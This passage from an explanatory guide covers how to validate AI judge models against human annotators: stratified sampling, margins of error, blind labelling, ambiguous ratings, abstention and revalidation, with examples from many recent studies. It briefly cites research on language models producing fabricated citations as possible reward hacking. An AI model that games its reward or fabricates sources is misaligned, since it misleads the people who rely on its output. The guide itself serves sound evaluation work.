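Requiring evidence barely helped, probably because the judge usually had the evidence already. The warning worked best, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive. The warning also prevented many useful corrections, although only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation.

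The Claude judges' most common error is easier to detect than a hidden bias, because the judge's findings contradict its verdict. A developer can look for these contradictions and have a person review those cases.

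## How to validate a judge against people

A developer can find out how far to trust a judge by having people label some of the items it has judged and comparing the two sets of labels. The replacement tests and correction formulas described earlier depend on such a sample, and neither can correct for labels on the wrong material or from the wrong people.

### The decision and the annotators

What to measure depends on what the developer will do with the verdicts, so it helps to write that down before collecting any labels.

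| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choose between two models | Whether the judge overrates one more than the other |
| Report what share of answers are good | Whether wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out |
| Send suspect answers to a reviewer | What share of flags are correct, and what share of real failures the judge flags |

A judge can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If it wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10, it gives the right count of good answers but makes 20 wrong decisions as a filter. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. As part of choosing each judge's model and rubric, the team wrote down the decision that judge was meant to support.

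The annotators should be people whose judgment matters for the decision, such as clinicians for medical advice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no experts to validate the judge, and the median number of experts was three. Experts can be hard to find in some fields, such as COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still use. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations without human labels may rely on one unchecked model to approve another's output.

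Annotators also need the same instructions and source documents as the judge.

### Which items to label

The validation items should come from the material the judge will assess, including answers from the models being compared. A simple random sample is fine for estimating the overall agreement rate, but it contains few of the rare cases that may matter most.

Suppose a developer can afford to have people label 300 items. Of the requests the judge will see, 90% are ordinary, 8% are difficult and 2% are adversarial, meaning that someone wrote them to cause a failure. A random sample would contain about 24 difficult items and 6 adversarial ones. The developer therefore takes 100 from each group, with these results:

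| Group | Share of requests | Agreement with people | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 94% | ±5 points |
| Difficult | 8% | 85% | ±7 points |
| Adversarial | 2% | 61% | ±10 points |

The margins come from the usual formula for a percentage, where p is the agreement rate and n the number of items:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the difficult group, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07, so the true rate is probably between 78% and 92%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

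Weighting each of the three rates by its group's share of requests gives 92.6%, which is a better estimate of the rate in use than the plain average of 80%. The margin for this overall figure is ±4.2 points, compared with about ±3 for a random sample of 300. Sampling by group makes the overall figure less precise, but it reveals that the judge does badly on adversarial items. If the developer wants the judge mainly to measure how often attacks succeed, the 61% rate on adversarial items matters far more than the overall figure.

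These margins assume that the items are independent. If the 100 difficult items are ten models' answers to ten questions, a judge that misunderstands one question may get all ten answers wrong. If errors on the same question have a correlation of just 0.2, the 100 items are as informative as about 36 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±7 to ±12 points. Ni (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found this problem with AI agents, because many of them attempt the same tasks. When the calculation ignored the grouping, a judge could appear safe to use on 98% of the agents' attempts, yet its error rate exceeded the chosen limit in 17.5% of resamples of the tasks. Ni's solution is to resample whole tasks when estimating the uncertainty. Spreading the labels over more questions also helps and costs little.

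A second judge can help find informative items for people to label. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used Claude Sonnet 5 to re-judge 3,000 responses that DeepSeek had judged, and the two disagreed on 252. One author labelled all of these, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. The author agreed with DeepSeek on about three in five of the disputed responses. Across all 504 labels, DeepSeek's unweighted agreement with the author was about 77%. This figure is too low for the full set because disputed responses were half of the labelled sample but only 8% of the 3,000. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 3,000 gives 91.4%.

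Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to choose the whole sample:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. A program calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over all items. Suppose the answer is 0.60.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to label and calculates the same correlation in each. By chance, one may have 0.45 and another 0.72.
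4. People label the subset that comes closest to 0.60. The correlation between the judge and people on that subset is the estimate of the judge's reliability.

Across 15 datasets, the estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the true value than estimates from random subsets, and developers could reach the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels. On one medical dataset, this saved up to $1,041.67. When the goal was only to tell whether a judge's reliability was above a set threshold, the method beat random selection in about 65% of comparisons.

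Unell and colleagues accept a biased estimate in exchange for a smaller average error. Their method also assumes that a subset typical of how the judge differs from other models is typical of how it differs from people. This assumption may fail when the other models share the judge's mistakes, as leading models often do. A developer who plans to correct the judge's scores later should keep a random or properly weighted sample, because the correction formulas require one.

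### Blind labels and the human ceiling

Annotators should label each item before they see the judge's verdict or reasons, since people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) combined a program and a judge to decide whether citations written by language models were real. The system was 96% accurate in the first validation. For the second, the researchers included more fabricated citations and hid the system's evidence during labelling, and accuracy fell to 72%. Blinding can't explain the whole drop, because the citations also came from different models.

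*MSI-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, and its annotators saw the judge's written evidence. The judge's kappa with them was 0.63, while their kappa with each other was 0.56, and the researchers concluded that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from another annotator. This is weaker support than it looks, because reading the judge's evidence may have made the annotators more likely to agree with it.

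To measure the human ceiling, at least two people have to label some of the same items independently. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test based on intelligence reports, three analysts each rated about 150 items, including 100 that all three rated. This covered 250 items with about 450 ratings per question, compared with 750 if every analyst had rated every item. The other two analysts matched the first analyst's ratings 78% of the time, the second's 69% and the third's 79%. A judge that matched an analyst 70% of the time would therefore have reached the ceiling for the second analyst but fallen 9 points short for the third.

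Reducing the overlap further saves money but makes the ceiling very uncertain. If two people share only 5% of 300 items, their agreement rate is based on 15 items. A rate of 80% then has a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time could be well above or well below the ceiling. With 25% overlap, or 75 items, the margin is about ±9 points.

According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (September 2026), developers with 5% overlap between pairs of annotators can make the wrong decision about whether to deploy a judge 25% of the time. When they choose among ten judges, they can miss the best one 65% of the time, compared with 90% if they picked at random. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not close to the pass mark. It also recommends choosing the shared items from the most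 informative groups, which can halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake. These numbers are a rough guide, because the summary is only two sentences long and doesn't describe the experiments.

Where shared annotators are impossible, developers can use the newer replacement test by Omar and colleagues.

### Items with more than one acceptable rating

People can also disagree because an item has more than one reasonable rating. A comment like "you people are unbelievable" could be an insult or a compliment, depending on the context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that asking raters to pick one answer for such items hides information the developer needs. If 50 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, half of the raters may think only "toxic" is right and the other half only "not toxic", or all 100 may think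 both answers are acceptable and choose at random. The researchers prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases.

Forcing raters to choose one answer can make a developer select the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic and 20 could be either. When people have to choose, they call the 20 unclear comments harmless. Judge A does the same but also calls 10 of the clearly toxic comments harmless, so it agrees with people on 90 comments. Judge B gets every clear comment right but calls the unclear ones toxic, so it agrees on only 80. If people and judges may select every acceptable answer, they all select both answers for the unclear comments, and the only remaining disagreements are Judge A's 10 errors.

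| What the raters may select | Judge A's agreement | Judge B's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 80% |
| Every acceptable answer | 90% | 100% |

The usual method would select judge A, even though judge B interprets the comments better and differs from people only in how it decides unclear cases.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models from around 2024 on 11 tasks, such as rating toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices. When they compared all the answers a rater would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. The human data behind this result are partly simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often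 people would also have accepted the other answer, and they tried a range of values. They could measure this rate for the judges, and it varied a lot. When judges chose the negative answer on fluency, one would also have accepted the positive answer about 10% of the time, and another 53% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can select every answer they find acceptable, though this takes more effort. A developer who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the data. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete data. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's distribution, because using only the majority label loses information about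 disagreement. Their method doesn't cover continuous scales, such as scores from 1 to 100.

Recording all acceptable answers also lets the developer decide later how to handle unclear items. A children's website may hide any comment that a reasonable person could call toxic, while a political forum may hide only comments that every reasonable person would call toxic.

### Errors by type and by model

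The 61% agreement on adversarial items in the example doesn't tell the developer what the judge gets wrong. Suppose people accepted 50 of the 100 answers and rejected 50:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 44 | 33 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 17 |

The judge correctly labels 88% of the good answers but only 34% of the bad ones, so it would let most successful attacks through. A developer who knows this can look for a stricter prompt or have people check the answers the judge accepts.

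*CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs, reports how many errors its judge, Claude Opus 5, made in each direction. Three people independently labelled 600 of the judge's decisions, in six groups of 100. The judge matched the majority on 556 of them, with 23 errors in one direction and 21 in the other. The errors were less balanced in one group, where people accepted 63 items and rejected 37. The judge wrongly rejected 4 of the 63 (6%) and wrongly accepted 7 of the 37 (19%). Publishing the counts lets readers calculate whichever measure suits their decision.

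Results by group can also show that the judge isn't the weak part of a system. In the second validation for the study of fake citations, the judge was right on 43 of the 45 citations it accepted against the program's recommendation. The judge never received the citations that the program accepted, and the program was right on only 12 of 20 of those.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Tang and Qu tested seven grammar validators on English items, and the validators matched the majority more often than a panel of five people did. But six of the seven did worse than a single person on F1, a score that drops when a validator misses bad items or raises false alarms. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments and concluded that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges can tell answers apart, because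 it doesn't correct for chance.

The developer needs the same breakdown for each model under test, which leaves few labels in each group. If the 300 items are split equally among three models, each model has about 33 items per group, and an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of ±12 points. That precision is enough to detect that the judge fails badly on one model's answers, but not to rank two similar models.

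### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can leave some cases undecided. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets it give a verdict only when it is confident enough, and uses human labels to set the required confidence. The developer chooses a target, such as 80% agreement with people, then looks for a confidence threshold above which the judge reliably meets it. Suppose people agree with 88 of 100 verdicts above some threshold. If the true rate were only 80%, a result at least that good would occur about 2.5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly sure the judge meets the target. Agreement on 84 of 100 would be too weak as evidence. Testing many thresholds on the same labels requires a stricter standard, since one may pass by luck.

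In one system, a cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement on nearly 80% of the items, even with models as small as Mistral 7B among the judges. The models' confidence scores were too low to decide the remaining fifth, which a developer can send to people. At the 2023 crowd price of 67 cents a comparison, labelling 2,000 undecided cases out of 10,000 would cost $1,340, compared with $6,700 for all 10,000.

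Ni applied a similar idea to AI agents, using a small judge trained for the purpose. With an allowed error rate of 10%, it could decide 30% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Stronger general models did not qualify on both of the main datasets, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily better at identifying which of its judgments are right.

The guarantee applies only to material like the human-labelled sample, and only on average across all accepted verdicts. It can hold even if the judge is confidently wrong about most adversarial items, as long as those items are rare. Reviewers who see only the uncertain cases will miss these errors, so people should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. The uncertain cases will also be harder than average, and crowd workers who agree on ordinary items may disagree on them.

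### Two validations in practice

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents pose as customers on bank and fashion shop websites, then recommend improvements. The researchers wanted a judge to decide which recommendations were useful. Three experts labelled 43 recommendations after reviewing logs and a video of each visit. As the judge, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.40 with the experts' majority label and approved 43% of the recommendations the majority had rejected. Adding one sentence asking for conservative judgments raised kappa to 0.48. The later GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

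The researchers compare these figures with a kappa of 0.72 between the experts and conclude that the judges reached 67% and 82% of the human level. But the experts reached 0.72 only after a debate in which they changed nine labels. Their kappa was 0.38 when they labelled independently, and by that standard either judge would look better than a person. A fairer measure of the human level would be how well each expert's first labels matched the final majority.

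The sample is also very small. With only 43 items, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, and the improvement from 0.40 to 0.48 may come from about two changed verdicts. Still, the judge was probably adequate for its main purpose of comparing the new system with an older one. It rated 45% of the new system's recommendations useful, compared with 24% of the older one's, and the main findings held when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

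MagicSchool uses judges to find rare failures in AI output for teachers and students, such as a mishandled crisis or a false claim, and flag them for analysts. When failures are rare, even an accurate judge mostly raises false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 replies are bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for at most 10 real failures. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and confirmed only 6% of them.

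The team changed the models behind some judges and rewrote rubrics so that only clear failures counted. Many of the judges now run up to five times on the same reply and flag it only if every run finds a failure. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The new judges raised 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were correct. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team wrote or generated as a check.

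This made the analysts' work much more manageable, but it doesn't show how many real failures the new judges miss. If one run flags a subtle failure 70% of the time, and the runs are independent, all three runs flag it only 34% of the time. The 570 severe cases can't show this loss because the team had dropped borderline ones. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the judges against human labels. Teachers could fill much of this gap by labeling a random sample of unflagged replies, with extra ones that only some of the runs flagged.

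### When to validate again

A validation applies only to the combination of judge, prompt and material it tested. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The replies had not become worse, but the team needed time to confirm that.

Smaller changes to a judge matter too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models with different prompts and rating scales. When the judges marked answers as right or wrong, the design rarely affected their accuracy, but a detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. A developer who checks only overall accuracy after such a change could miss a shift from accepting wrong answers to rejecting right ones, or the reverse.

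Not every change requires new human labels:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model or version | Run the new judge on the items people have already labelled |
| Wording of the prompt | The same, if the judge's question still means what the annotators' question meant |
| Criteria in the rubric | Have people relabel the items |
| Model under test | Have people label a sample of its answers |
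| Subject, language or type of user | Have people label a sample of the new material |

Comparing two judges item by item on the same items is more sensitive than comparing their overall agreement rates, because only the items on which their verdicts differ affect the result. If a new judge corrects 20 of the old one's errors on 300 items and makes 10 new ones, it is probably better, but a difference that large could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). Developers should also set aside some labelled items and not look at them while adjusting the prompt.

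Between validations, a developer can run the judge on a fixed set of items at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October guidance recommends scoring the same output several times to check the judge's consistency, and running at least two different models to spot when their verdicts start to diverge. Divergence is a good reason to collect new human labels, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are still reliable, because judges often make the same mistakes.
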